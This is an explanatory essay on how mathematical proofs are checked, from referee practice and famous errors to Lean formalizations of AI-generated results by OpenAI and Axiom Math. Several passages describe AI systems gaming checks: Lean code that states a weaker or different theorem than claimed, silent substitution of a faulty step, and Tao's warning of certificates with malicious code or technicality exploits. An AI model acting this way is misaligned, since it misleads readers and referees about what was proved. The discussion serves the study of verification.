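By the early 1990s, physicists were producing striking mathematical claims without proofs. *Editors' remarks* asked what standard the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* should apply to a paper that used loose methods from physics to gain insights into mathematics. It said the journal would not reject a paper merely because not everybody accepted its ideas.

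In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that authors label speculative work openly, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". A large share of the credit would go to whoever supplied the rigorous proof. Jaffe and Quinn took it for granted that speculation was valuable, but worried that readers could not tell which results they could rely on. They also feared that a person who announced a result loosely would take the credit, leaving nobody with a reason to prove it. One of their cautionary examples was the Italian school of algebraic geometry.

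The replies appeared in 1994 in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*. Michael Atiyah thought the proposal too restrictive, because new areas need a bolder style at the start. Saunders Mac Lane defended proof and saw no reason for mathematics to copy physics. The physicist Daniel Friedan asked whether mathematicians really found it hard to detect the level of rigor for themselves. He thought that people who test a speculative idea already get plenty of credit when they refute it, or when the proof is difficult or original. James Glimm supported "truth in advertising" and argued that work across two disciplines should meet the standards of both.

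Friedan's question is easier to dismiss for AI than for human authors, because a specialist can often tell from a physicist's paper where the proof stops, but a language model can write a guess in the same confident style as a theorem. Labels never became compulsory, though Tian and Narayanan's levels for information theory are a similar modern proposal. Their levels record who has checked an argument, while Jaffe and Quinn wanted to know whether its author was offering a proof.

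Individual editors still enforce their own standards for what may be called a proof. In *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be*, Zeilberger (2017) describes submitting a paper to a combinatorics journal as a "proof" of a conjecture "modulo a finite amount of routine calculations". The paper gave a plan that would yield a rigorous proof once a computer had done enough work. The editor insisted on the title "A Proposal for a Possible Computer Proof". Zeilberger called this attitude religious dogmatism, although the new title described the paper quite accurately. He and two colleagues finished the calculations and published a full proof in 2011.

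### What different fields leave out

Most differences between fields are less dramatic than these disputes. They consist of habits that insiders hardly notice, such as the following:

| Field | What authors often leave out | What readers then have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Formulas for a deformation that a picture makes clear | The deformation is continuous and nothing tears or crosses on the way |
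| Analysis | The values of constants, often all written as C even when they change from line to line | No constant depends on a quantity that later goes to infinity |
| Combinatorics | Rounding, small values of n, and cases that resemble one already done | The estimate has room for the rounding, and the cases really are alike |
| Theoretical computer science | The low-level details of an algorithm, and sometimes long proofs that a conference paper leaves to a "full version" | Someone could write a program that runs as fast as claimed, and the full version exists |

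Mathematicians in different fields skip different details, usually without harm. A combinatorialist who splits n points into two sets of size n/2 knows that n may be odd, but one extra point doesn't affect a rough estimate. An analyst who writes an error as C/n expects it to vanish as n grows, but if C is actually 3n, the error stays at 3 and the proof fails. Analysts therefore check for hidden dependence on n and for swapped limits, while a topologist might worry more about whether two surfaces can be moved apart.

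Formalization removes these omissions, but how much work it takes also depends on the field. Filling in a rounding step is much easier than turning a picture of a deformation into formulas. Riehl notes that the difficulties "vary tremendously between subfields" and that some fields may need new foundations designed for them.

### Naming the checkers

In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) describes a proof as an explanation to a particular audience. He quotes De Toffoli's view that the criteria for an acceptable proof depend on the community and the time. An AI system has no community of its own, so it learns which omissions count as acceptable from the texts and verdicts it is trained on.

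The calculus experiment suggests how much this could matter. Suppose a panel of three mathematicians decides by majority, and each accepts the argument independently at the rate for their group. A panel of applied mathematicians would accept it half the time, but a panel of pure mathematicians only about one time in 13. A model trained on the verdicts of all 109 participants would learn an acceptance rate of 27%, which describes neither group. A model trained only on the applied mathematicians' verdicts might keep leaving out a step that most pure mathematicians want to see.

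The human-checkable standard therefore needs to specify which experts checked the proof, what field they work in, and which steps they took on trust. Given what happened with the Italian school, it would also be sensible to include at least one reader from outside the author's tradition. The comments on the unit distance proof came close to this, since they show readers whose verdict on the number theory deserves the most weight.

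## How referees check proofs and which errors reach print

For most published theorems, only one expert, an anonymous referee, was assigned to check the proof before publication. Journals in other sciences usually ask for two or more reports, but mathematics editors tend to think a careful reading takes too much work to do twice. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight publisher employees, and on 100 technical referee reports. The interviewees said refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average. Some had spent 50 hours on one paper, and one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks.

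The most prestigious journals split refereeing into two stages. Senior mathematicians first give quick opinions on whether the result matters. If they like it, the editor looks for somebody else, often younger, to check the proof. One editor explained that older referees tend to skip the author's proof of a lemma when they can see how to prove it themselves.

### How many referees check every line?

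Nobody has a reliable figure for how thoroughly referees check proofs, because the studies rely on self-reports from editors and referees. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and received 13 replies. Of the 11 editors who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six wanted referees to check every proof in detail and five thought checking some of the proofs was enough. One of the six added that, to be reasonable, they were happy to find a referee who checked some of them.

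On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average estimate was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of mid-level journals. Only four editors from each of these groups replied, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they work out a paper's structure first and then concentrate on the few places where the main difficulty must lie, rather than reading line by line. One opened a 70-page paper at page 37, having thought about the problem before and knowing the hard part had to be there. Referees also look closely at results that seem too strong for the methods used, and at passages where the writing suddenly becomes less careful. They often skip what looks plausible. One referee found the first part of a 34-page paper so good that they believed the second part without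 checking it. Greiffenhagen notes that Line Andersen heard much the same from seven mathematicians, who typically checked in detail only the results that looked surprising or suspicious.

This is a sensible way to spend ten hours on a human author's paper, but it works less well on AI text, where the writing may not show which steps are doubtful.

Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, surveyed 118 mathematicians at top American departments and concluded that refereeing a proof differs substantially from reading a published one. Readers of published proofs mostly want ideas and insight, and do not usually aim to check correctness. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians and identified three ways of reading a proof: relying on other people who have read it, going through it line by line,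 and taking it in larger blocks.

The survey is weaker evidence about referees than its size suggests. Dreher and Heinze point out that only 28% of participants were faculty and more than half had never refereed a paper.

People may also describe their own reading inaccurately. In the survey, 92% of participants agreed that they often skim a proof before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tested this by tracking the eye movements of ten mathematicians as each read a research paper they had chosen. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the sessions lasted 17 to 65 minutes. None skimmed first, if skimming means reaching the last third of the paper in the first third of the time. They were reading as if to write a short summary for a database, so the experiment does not show how they referee. But if mathematicians are wrong about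 whether they skim, they could also be wrong about how carefully they check proofs.

In *How to referee a math paper* (2024), Eric Rowland writes that he has refereed more than 90 papers and felt after most of them that he had done a bad job. The authors had worked on their proofs for months, and he could spare a few days or, more realistically, a few hours.

### Trusting the author

All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author mainly responsible for correctness. One put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at 85%. Several defended checking known authors less strictly, because referees have little time and a good track record is useful evidence. One editor told Geist and colleagues that some papers by well-known authors need almost no checking, but that good results from less-known authors need a full check.

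In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report that 54 mathematicians who had refereed papers were divided on whether it was common for a trusted author's name to make them very confident in a submitted proof, with 39% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. They also describe an experiment in which 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive an informal argument was. Those who were told that it came from a textbook by the famous analyst J. E. Littlewood rated it more than 17 points higher, out of 100, than those who were not. The researchers found no such effect with deductive proofs, although those proofs may have been too simple for the author's name to matter.

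With an AI-written proof, there may be no author who has checked it, and a referee who assumes otherwise will check too little.

Editors sometimes accept a paper with hardly any checking. In 1953, *Econometrica* was considering a paper by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu on when an economy has prices that balance supply and demand. One reviewer, the mathematician Cecil Phipps, strongly opposed publication. The other sent a few lines and four typographical corrections. An associate editor commented in detail but decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly, and the journal accepted the paper. Its main theorem became a foundation of mathematical economics, but the referees' reports had given the editors little reason to accept it.

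### What referees find

Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a proof. More often, they reach a step they cannot follow. Greiffenhagen quotes referees who say that a proof has a gap but do not know how serious it is. In one case, a referee objected to a proof and then wrote in the next round of review that the result seemed straightforward after all.

A gap in a written proof may be harmless. Fallis distinguishes steps that an author checked but left out for brevity from steps that the author never tried to verify. The two can look identical on the page, so the referee has to ask the author. Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailed Wiles questions for a whole summer. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he attended Wiles's lectures on the proof. Wiles later repaired the proof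 with Richard Taylor.

Sometimes the author is convinced that a proof is correct and the referee is not, but neither can prove the other wrong. One editor could not get anyone to comment on a paper, and learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but nobody had found a mistake.

A second referee might catch an error that the first missed. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that each additional expert who checks a proof makes a substantial error less likely, because experts check in different ways. If each referee has a 50% chance of missing a particular error, independently of the others, three referees will all miss it one time in eight. But the extra reports add almost nothing if all three referees trust the same famous author and skip the same plausible lemma.

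Most errors that get past referees are found when somebody tries to use the result or prove it another way. According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, the person who finds the error is often the author. One mathematician found a serious mistake in his own paper while correcting the printer's proofs and withdrew the paper. Somebody else proved the theorem two years later. Errors in papers that nobody uses may never be found.

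### Five errors that lasted

The following cases are famous, so they say little about ordinary papers, but they show how differently a proof can fail:

| Result | How long the problem lasted | How it came to light | Is the theorem true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem | 1879 to 1890 | Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method fails | Yes |
| Wilhelm Grunwald's theorem on powers | 1933 to 1948 | Shianghao Wang found a counterexample | No, but a version with exceptions is |
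| Henri Dulac's theorem on limit cycles | 1923 to about 1981 | Yulij Ilyashenko found a gap in the argument | Yes |
| A theorem on spaces by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky | 1991 to 2013 | Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample in 1998, and Voevodsky found the error in 2013 | No |
| The "quasithin" case in the classification of finite simple groups | 1983 to 2004 | Specialists realized that the manuscript covering it was incomplete | Yes |

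Kempe's error was in a method for recoloring maps. Suppose every region except one has a color, and the last region has five neighbors that use all four colors. Kempe freed a color for it by swapping two colors along a connected chain of regions. With five neighbors he needed two such swaps, and each works by itself. Heawood showed that the first swap can alter the chain the second depends on, so that two neighboring regions end up with the same color. The method still proves that five colors are enough, and Appel and Haken used Kempe's chains in their proof.

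Dulac studied certain equations of motion in the plane. A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby paths spiral towards or away from, and he claimed that each equation has only finitely many. If a path starts at distance x from a boundary and returns at distance P(x) after one trip around, closed loops correspond to solutions of P(x) = x. Dulac approximated P by a series and assumed that if the series is just x, then P(x) is exactly x. A function such as

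P(x) = x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x)

shows why this does not follow. The extra term shrinks faster than any power of x as x approaches 0, so it is invisible in the series. But it equals 0 infinitely often near 0, which would allow infinitely many loops. Jean Écalle and Ilyashenko published new proofs in the early 1990s, each the length of a book.

The quasithin case was different because no journal had published a faulty proof of it. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that mathematicians had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. He believed that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with the quasithin groups, a family of relatively small ones, but Mason never completed his long manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. By then, people had cited the classification theorem for about two decades,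 although no referee had been able to check the missing part of its proof.

In these three cases the theorem still held, and so did most of the work that relied on it. When a theorem is false, mathematicians have to recheck every result that uses it.

In its modern form, Grunwald's theorem said that if a number is an nth power modulo every prime, with finitely many exceptions, then it is an nth power. Wang's counterexample uses 16 and n = 8. We can factor

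x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2).

For any odd prime, at least one of 2, −2 and −1 is a square modulo that prime, so one of the factors of x⁸ − 16 is zero modulo that prime for some x. This makes 16 an eighth power modulo every odd prime. For example, 3⁸ = 6561, which leaves the same remainder as 16 when divided by 7. But 16 is not the eighth power of any rational number, since 1⁸ = 1 and 2⁸ = 256. This counterexample takes a few minutes to check, yet George Whaples had published a second, independent proof of the false theorem in 1942 without exposing the error.

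Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a certain algebraic structure can describe every space up to a flexible kind of deformation. Simpson argued in 1998 that this structure cannot describe even the ordinary sphere, but he did not identify the wrong step in their proof. Voevodsky read Simpson's argument and concluded that Simpson had made the mistake. According to *The Reader Number*, Voevodsky found his own error in 2013, 22 years after publication.

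Voevodsky, who already had a Fields medal for other work, turned to proof assistants partly because of errors in his own papers. Riehl quotes his remark that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

The formal standard would have blocked all five arguments, since none could have passed a kernel as a complete proof. The human-checkable standard let through the four that appeared in print. A grader might reasonably have given Kempe's proof a high mark for its ideas, but a high mark for the Kapranov and Voevodsky proof would have encouraged people to believe something false.

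### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler suggested that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the familiar pyramid of oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Hales's 1998 proof reduced the infinitely many possible packings to a finite list of about 5,000 local arrangements, and he used a computer to show that none could beat the pyramid. The calculations for each arrangement involved linear programming, a standard method of finding a quantity's largest value under a set of constraints. The proof came with about 3 gigabytes of computer files.

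After four years, the 12 referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* stopped checking Hales's proof. They were "99% certain" it was correct but had not fully checked the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future. The journal published a version of it in 2005.

This verdict was an overall rating, not based on a measured error rate. It also did not identify which part of the proof was most in doubt. The referees had checked much of the prose, so the remaining doubt was mostly about the programs and the numbers they produced.

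Hales had faced the same problem as a reader. Geist and colleagues quote him on Frederick Almgren's 1,728-page preprint about surfaces of minimal area. Hales wondered how he could become confident enough to cite it, and thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year.

Hales began a project to formalize his proof, which took 11 years and finished in 2014. The paper describing the result is 29 pages long and has 22 authors. The team used the proof assistant HOL Light for the main mathematical argument and the numerical inequalities. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle to check that Hales's list of arrangements, which he had encoded as graphs, was complete. They found that it was, and that 2,771 graphs would have been enough instead of his 5,128.

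Along the way, Hales and several colleagues reorganized the proof and published a list of errors in the original, all of which they could repair. The referees were therefore right to believe the theorem, although the text they checked contained mistakes.

The formal proof replaced the referees' confidence in 3 gigabytes of calculations with confidence in two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The final theorem in HOL Light assumes the Isabelle result, so somebody still has to confirm that both systems state that result in the same way.

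### How often are published proofs wrong?

The best-known estimate is that half of all published mathematics papers are flawed. Philip Davis wrote in 1972 that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him this, partly in jest. The editor had seen many papers, but he did not explain how he had counted or whether a misprint made a paper flawed.

In 1935, Maurice Lecat published a list of about 500 errors by some 330 mathematicians. The list shows that good mathematicians make mistakes, but we cannot calculate an error rate from it, because Lecat did not count the correct papers from the same period or examine all papers equally closely.

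Joseph Grcar's *Errors and corrections in mathematics literature* (2013) counts corrections that journals have published. Anyone can repeat the count, and it has a clear denominator, the number of papers. But it includes only errors that somebody noticed, the author admitted and the journal agreed to correct. A field with few corrections could have careful authors or inattentive readers. The three retractions among OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts (0.4%) have the same limitation. The manuscripts had been public for only a few weeks and few people had studied most of them, so 0.4% is at best a minimum for the error rate.

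Melvyn Nathanson has written that he often finds mistakes in journal articles and regards the literature as unreliable. But most of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed thought serious mistakes were rare, and he points out that mathematicians retell stories about errors in top journals because such errors are unusual. Both views could be right if Nathanson counts every mistake and the editors count only fatal ones.

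A better estimate would need a random sample of papers, a thorough check of each one, and a rule for separating misprints, repairable gaps and false theorems. Formalization now makes the thorough check more realistic. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, completed the work in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

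This is the largest test of human checking so far, and the main theorem passed, provided that the definitions in the formal version are right. Xena notes that those definitions still need human review. The result fits Alma Steingart's account, quoted by Greiffenhagen, of how the whole community of specialists working on the classification came to act as a "sieve" that separated local errors from serious ones. But it doesn't show that human checking works as well for an ordinary paper, because the classification attracted decades of attention from experts, who had already found and filled the quasithin gap.

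Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection includes 350 hard test problems with known answers, as well as a list of unsolved ones. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes Epoch AI's review of the 350 problems, which was done with the help of AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later it released a corrected set, having revised 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147, or 42% of the original 350.

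Stump and colleagues found errors in their own collection too. They had asked 49 mathematicians for research-level questions with a single definite answer. Several contributors found mistakes when they had to write out full solutions. An AI review then flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revisions, mostly minor, and the removal of three questions. Contributors later corrected four more answers, three of them to match GPT-5.5 Pro's. The final collection has 100 questions.

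These figures count errors among a known number of problems, while most estimates for journals lack such a total. But they don't measure the error rate of published theorems, because a wrong answer can come from a correct theorem and a slip in the last calculation, and mathematicians had not spent years building on these answers. The figures do suggest that experts often make mistakes in difficult work that few other people read, which describes much of the journal literature. When such questions are used to judge AI systems, a wrong answer key also causes correct solutions to be rejected.

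### The new rules at STOC

Refereeing already depended on authors to do most of the checking before AI-written papers arrived. The strain is greatest in theoretical computer science, where researchers publish many of their main theorems at conferences with fixed deadlines. Geist and colleagues report that three or four committee members usually handle each paper, and either write a report themselves or find someone else to do it, typically within three to four weeks. They add that a reviewer may openly say that they did not check the details.

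Reviewers do agree with each other more than those in some other sciences. Geist and colleagues measured this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate that chance alone would produce. If reviewers agree 80% of the time and chance would give 60%, then κ = 0.5. Seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56, and one in mathematics scored 0.78. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. But the reviewers were recommending whether to accept a paper, and they can agree about that without having checked the proof.

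STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the field's leading conferences. Its program committee changed the rules for the 2027 meeting and gave its reasons in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). The committee's main concern is that AI now lets people write papers about important problems without understanding what they have written. It allows both authors and reviewers to use AI, but it has added these requirements:

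- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and show the authors' names.
- Each submission needs a video in which one of the authors explains the work.

The limit addresses the volume of submissions, but the conference's public list for 2027 still had 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous meetings. With three reviewers per paper, the conference needs about 5,000 reports instead of 2,400.

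The video is meant to restore what referees used to take for granted, that at least one person understands the proof and has thought about where it might fail. A committee member can watch it much faster than check a long argument, and it may expose an author who cannot explain the key step. But an author can rehearse a good explanation of a proof with a hidden error, as Kempe could have done, and a correct proof that nobody yet understands would do badly. Publishing names and papers early gives authors a reason to be careful and lets outsiders look for mistakes before the committee decides. It also lets reviewers see who wrote each paper, so they may again check famous authors' work less carefully.

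## Whether a machine-checked proof establishes the intended theorem

According to *AxQM* (2026), which translates the exercises of a quantum computing textbook into Lean, a referee of a formal proof only has to check that the statement has the right mathematical meaning and can trust the kernel to verify the proof. The referee no longer has to search a long argument for a weak step.

A machine-checked proof may fail to establish the intended theorem because the formal statement means something else or because the checker has a soundness bug. In 2026, mismatched statements affected many more results than soundness bugs did.

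### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, slightly rearranged, is:

```lean
∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers (ℕ), because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ holds when all three are 0. The actual theorem covers only positive integers. Requiring only c to be positive would not fix the statement, because 0³ + 5³ = 5³. Requiring both a and b to be positive would fix it, since c must then be positive too.

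Lean compiles the faulty version because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. But nobody can prove a false statement with a working checker, so people tend to discover this kind of mistake when they try to prove the statement.

A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author means to add the condition a < c but writes c < a instead. Then cⁿ is always smaller than aⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ, and the proof takes a few lines. Lean would accept it, and anyone who read only the theorem's name would think that Lean had checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

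### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

An expert can spot these mistakes because the statement fits on one line and uses only familiar terms from Mathlib. Mathlib now has over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), but it still lacks many that research mathematics needs. When a theorem depends on a missing definition, its authors have to write their own, and a reader has to check that too.

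Buzzard gives two examples on Xena of formal statements that depend on a lot of code. The first is a statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry, that has been proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formalized conjectures. It relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The second is Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups. The file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, including about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. These define, among other things, the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

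He thinks that by far the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof should exist. This is a good argument, but it works only for mistakes that make the theorem false. A definition that was too broad would add groups to the list and make the theorem easier to prove. The statement of the Hodge conjecture lacks even this support, because nobody has proved it.

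In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Timothy Chow pointed out that it is harder to check that Lean has validated some lemma in a preprint than to check a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture. Many people will look at a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but an average referee would find it very hard to establish that a theorem in an author's Lean file is the same as Lemma 4.2 in the paper, even if the author is honest and helpful.

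### Lean code that proves something else

Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and his impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement, but a reader who sees the attached Lean file could easily conclude that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

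Another kind of mismatch occurs when the code proves the intended theorem with a different argument from the paper's. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies between prose and code in work from OpenAI and Axiom Math and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the code used a different method from the one described in the paper. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Cole that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, but that he worries less about differences in the argument because Lean has checked the one in the code.

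That attitude is right for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is little help to someone who reads the paper to learn the proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. They find that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's acceptance of the formal proof gives no reason to trust the written argument. An AI system that has to turn a written proof into code that compiles may replace a faulty step with a valid one without saying so, leaving the fault in the paper.

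Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. Their theorem applies to methods that have to work on every possible text. A person or a program can still translate a typical paper correctly, so their practical examples are more worrying than the theorem.

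Vechev's group built HumanLean to produce code that people can read alongside the paper. The group used it to formalize nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. Nine is a small sample, though, and if each paper had a 13% chance of a mismatch, the rate at which OpenAI's code missed the main theorem, there would still be about a 28% chance of no mismatches in all nine.

### Tao's warning about certificates

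In February 2026, as people prepared to announce AI-generated solutions to the First Proof problems, Tao warned that a "Lean certificate" can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. He listed these dangers:

- The proof may use axioms beyond the standard three.
- It may contain malicious code that interferes with how Lean works.
- The formal statement may have a subtle error that lets the proof succeed on a technicality. This is a particular risk if AI wrote the statement as well.

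Niels Voss recalled in the 2025 discussion that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean, were invalid. A bug in an old version of Lean had let certain unfinished steps pass without a warning. The bug was outside the kernel, and anyone who printed the list of axioms would have seen the problem.

Comparator can handle most of Tao's list. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, its guarantee holds only if the user has not already compiled the submitted proof, because compiling it could let its code tamper with the trusted file containing the theorem statement. Someone must also still check that this statement expresses the intended theorem.

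### Are statements short enough to check?

Supporters of the formal standard can reply that reading a statement is far less work than refereeing a proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) tested this by measuring the Lean files for the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so a reader has to check only about 0.26% of the code. The statement of the most disputed result is 223 lines long, and if the other files have lines of similar length, all the statements together come to about 1,700 lines.

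So the reply is right about length, but the 12 statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorems. Someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term. The amount of work varies a lot. The statement about Ramsey numbers needs only 3 new definitions, while the one about the closest vector problem (finding the point of a lattice nearest to a given point) needs 40. These include its own definitions of Turing machines and of NP, a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If those definitions are wrong, the theorem may not show that the problem is hard in the usual sense.

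Kallel and El Louadi write that the files import Mathlib but do not use its definitions of the central notions. Mathlib may often have had no such definitions. Joseph Myers said in the 2025 discussion that DeepMind's collection of conjectures already contained more than 4,000 lines of supporting material missing from Mathlib. He said the remedy was to move more of it into Mathlib, where experts review it once for everybody.

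According to Kallel and El Louadi, OpenAI's files list the August code's review status as "agent-reviewed". They conclude that no human expert checked whether the statements were faithful. The label doesn't quite establish this, since people at OpenAI may have read the statements informally, but it gives outsiders no reason to skip the check.

A statement can also be wrong in a way that is easy to miss even when every definition is right. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by

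π/√18 + c/r.

The intended and formal statements both bound a packing's density in a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant. In the intended statement, one c works for every packing. In the formal statement, each packing can have its own c, as a reader named Scharf pointed out in 2017. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant c". Suppose c is 10 for one packing and 1,000 for another. In a ball of radius 100, the density of the first can exceed π/√18 by at most 0.1. The bound for the second is more than 10, which is useless because no density exceeds 1. The formal version is weaker, but it still implies what Kepler claimed, because c/r shrinks to 0 for each packing as the ball grows.

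### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the August results is a counterexample to Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them. Within a day, someone posted a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups fail one of the conjecture's conditions, which requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other people found an apparent error in its group theory. The institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website. The dispute was still unresolved four weeks later.

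Kallel and El Louadi take this as evidence that a formal proof can leave a community unable to decide what somebody has proved. They say an auditor could not settle the matter by reading the statement alone, because the critics question whether certain lemmas apply to the groups in the construction. But they also report that the formal statement explicitly includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that OpenAI's groups satisfy it, and a misapplied lemma would have made the proof fail. This objection should therefore be wrong unless there is a soundness bug.

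The other definitions are more likely to contain errors. Connes's conjecture involves property (T), a condition on how a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which often have infinitely many dimensions. The Lean definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same "universe" as the group, roughly those below a certain size. Kallel and El Louadi don't call this a mistake, but the kernel cannot check whether the restriction matters. It is probably harmless, since groups with property (T) are countable and fairly small Hilbert spaces are enough to test them.

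Kallel and El Louadi argue more generally that no machine can settle whether a formal statement matches an informal question. To prove the match, we would first have to write the question formally. Someone would then have to ask whether that version matches the question, and so on until a person simply judges that it does. They trace the idea to the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that no proof can establish that a program matches the physical machine it runs on.

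The argument rules out a formal proof that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but it doesn't rule out useful evidence from machines. A language model can read the paper and the Lean code side by side, as a person does, and researchers can measure how often it is wrong. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool called LeanTrail that works this way. Ordinary search finds a few Lean theorems that might correspond to a result in the paper, a model judges whether any of them has the same meaning, and a separate check looks for unfinished parts in the proof.

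### Ways to test a statement

One way to test a formal statement, beyond reading it, is to remove each condition and see what goes wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this with the Riemann hypothesis, using Lean to prove what each condition contributes. Without the condition that excludes the trivial zeros, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2.

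The condition that excludes 1 has an odder history. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. As a result, Mathlib's zeta function has a meaningless value at 1, which works out as

(γ − log 4π)/2 ≈ −0.977,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it did not exclude 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had happened to be 0, the formal Riemann hypothesis would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with prime numbers. Since it isn't 0, the extra condition makes no difference, and Lean can prove that too.

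The person who wrote the original theorem can also check whether the Lean statement matches it. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that lists each assumption in a Lean theorem next to the matching phrase in the paper and marks any that are missing from the paper. The author can then confirm the statement piece by piece without reading the Lean proof. On a paper by its own developers, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

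*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes Lean code, written entirely by language models, that proves a result behind a famous theorem in quantum computing. Comparator confirmed that the code proves the target statement. The project team and one of the original paper's authors then checked the target statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's most basic terms, for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions.

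This is good practice, and other projects could copy it when the theorem has a human author. A new theorem from an AI system may not have one. The closest substitute is a group of experts who agree on what would count as a solution.

### The Yang–Mills committee

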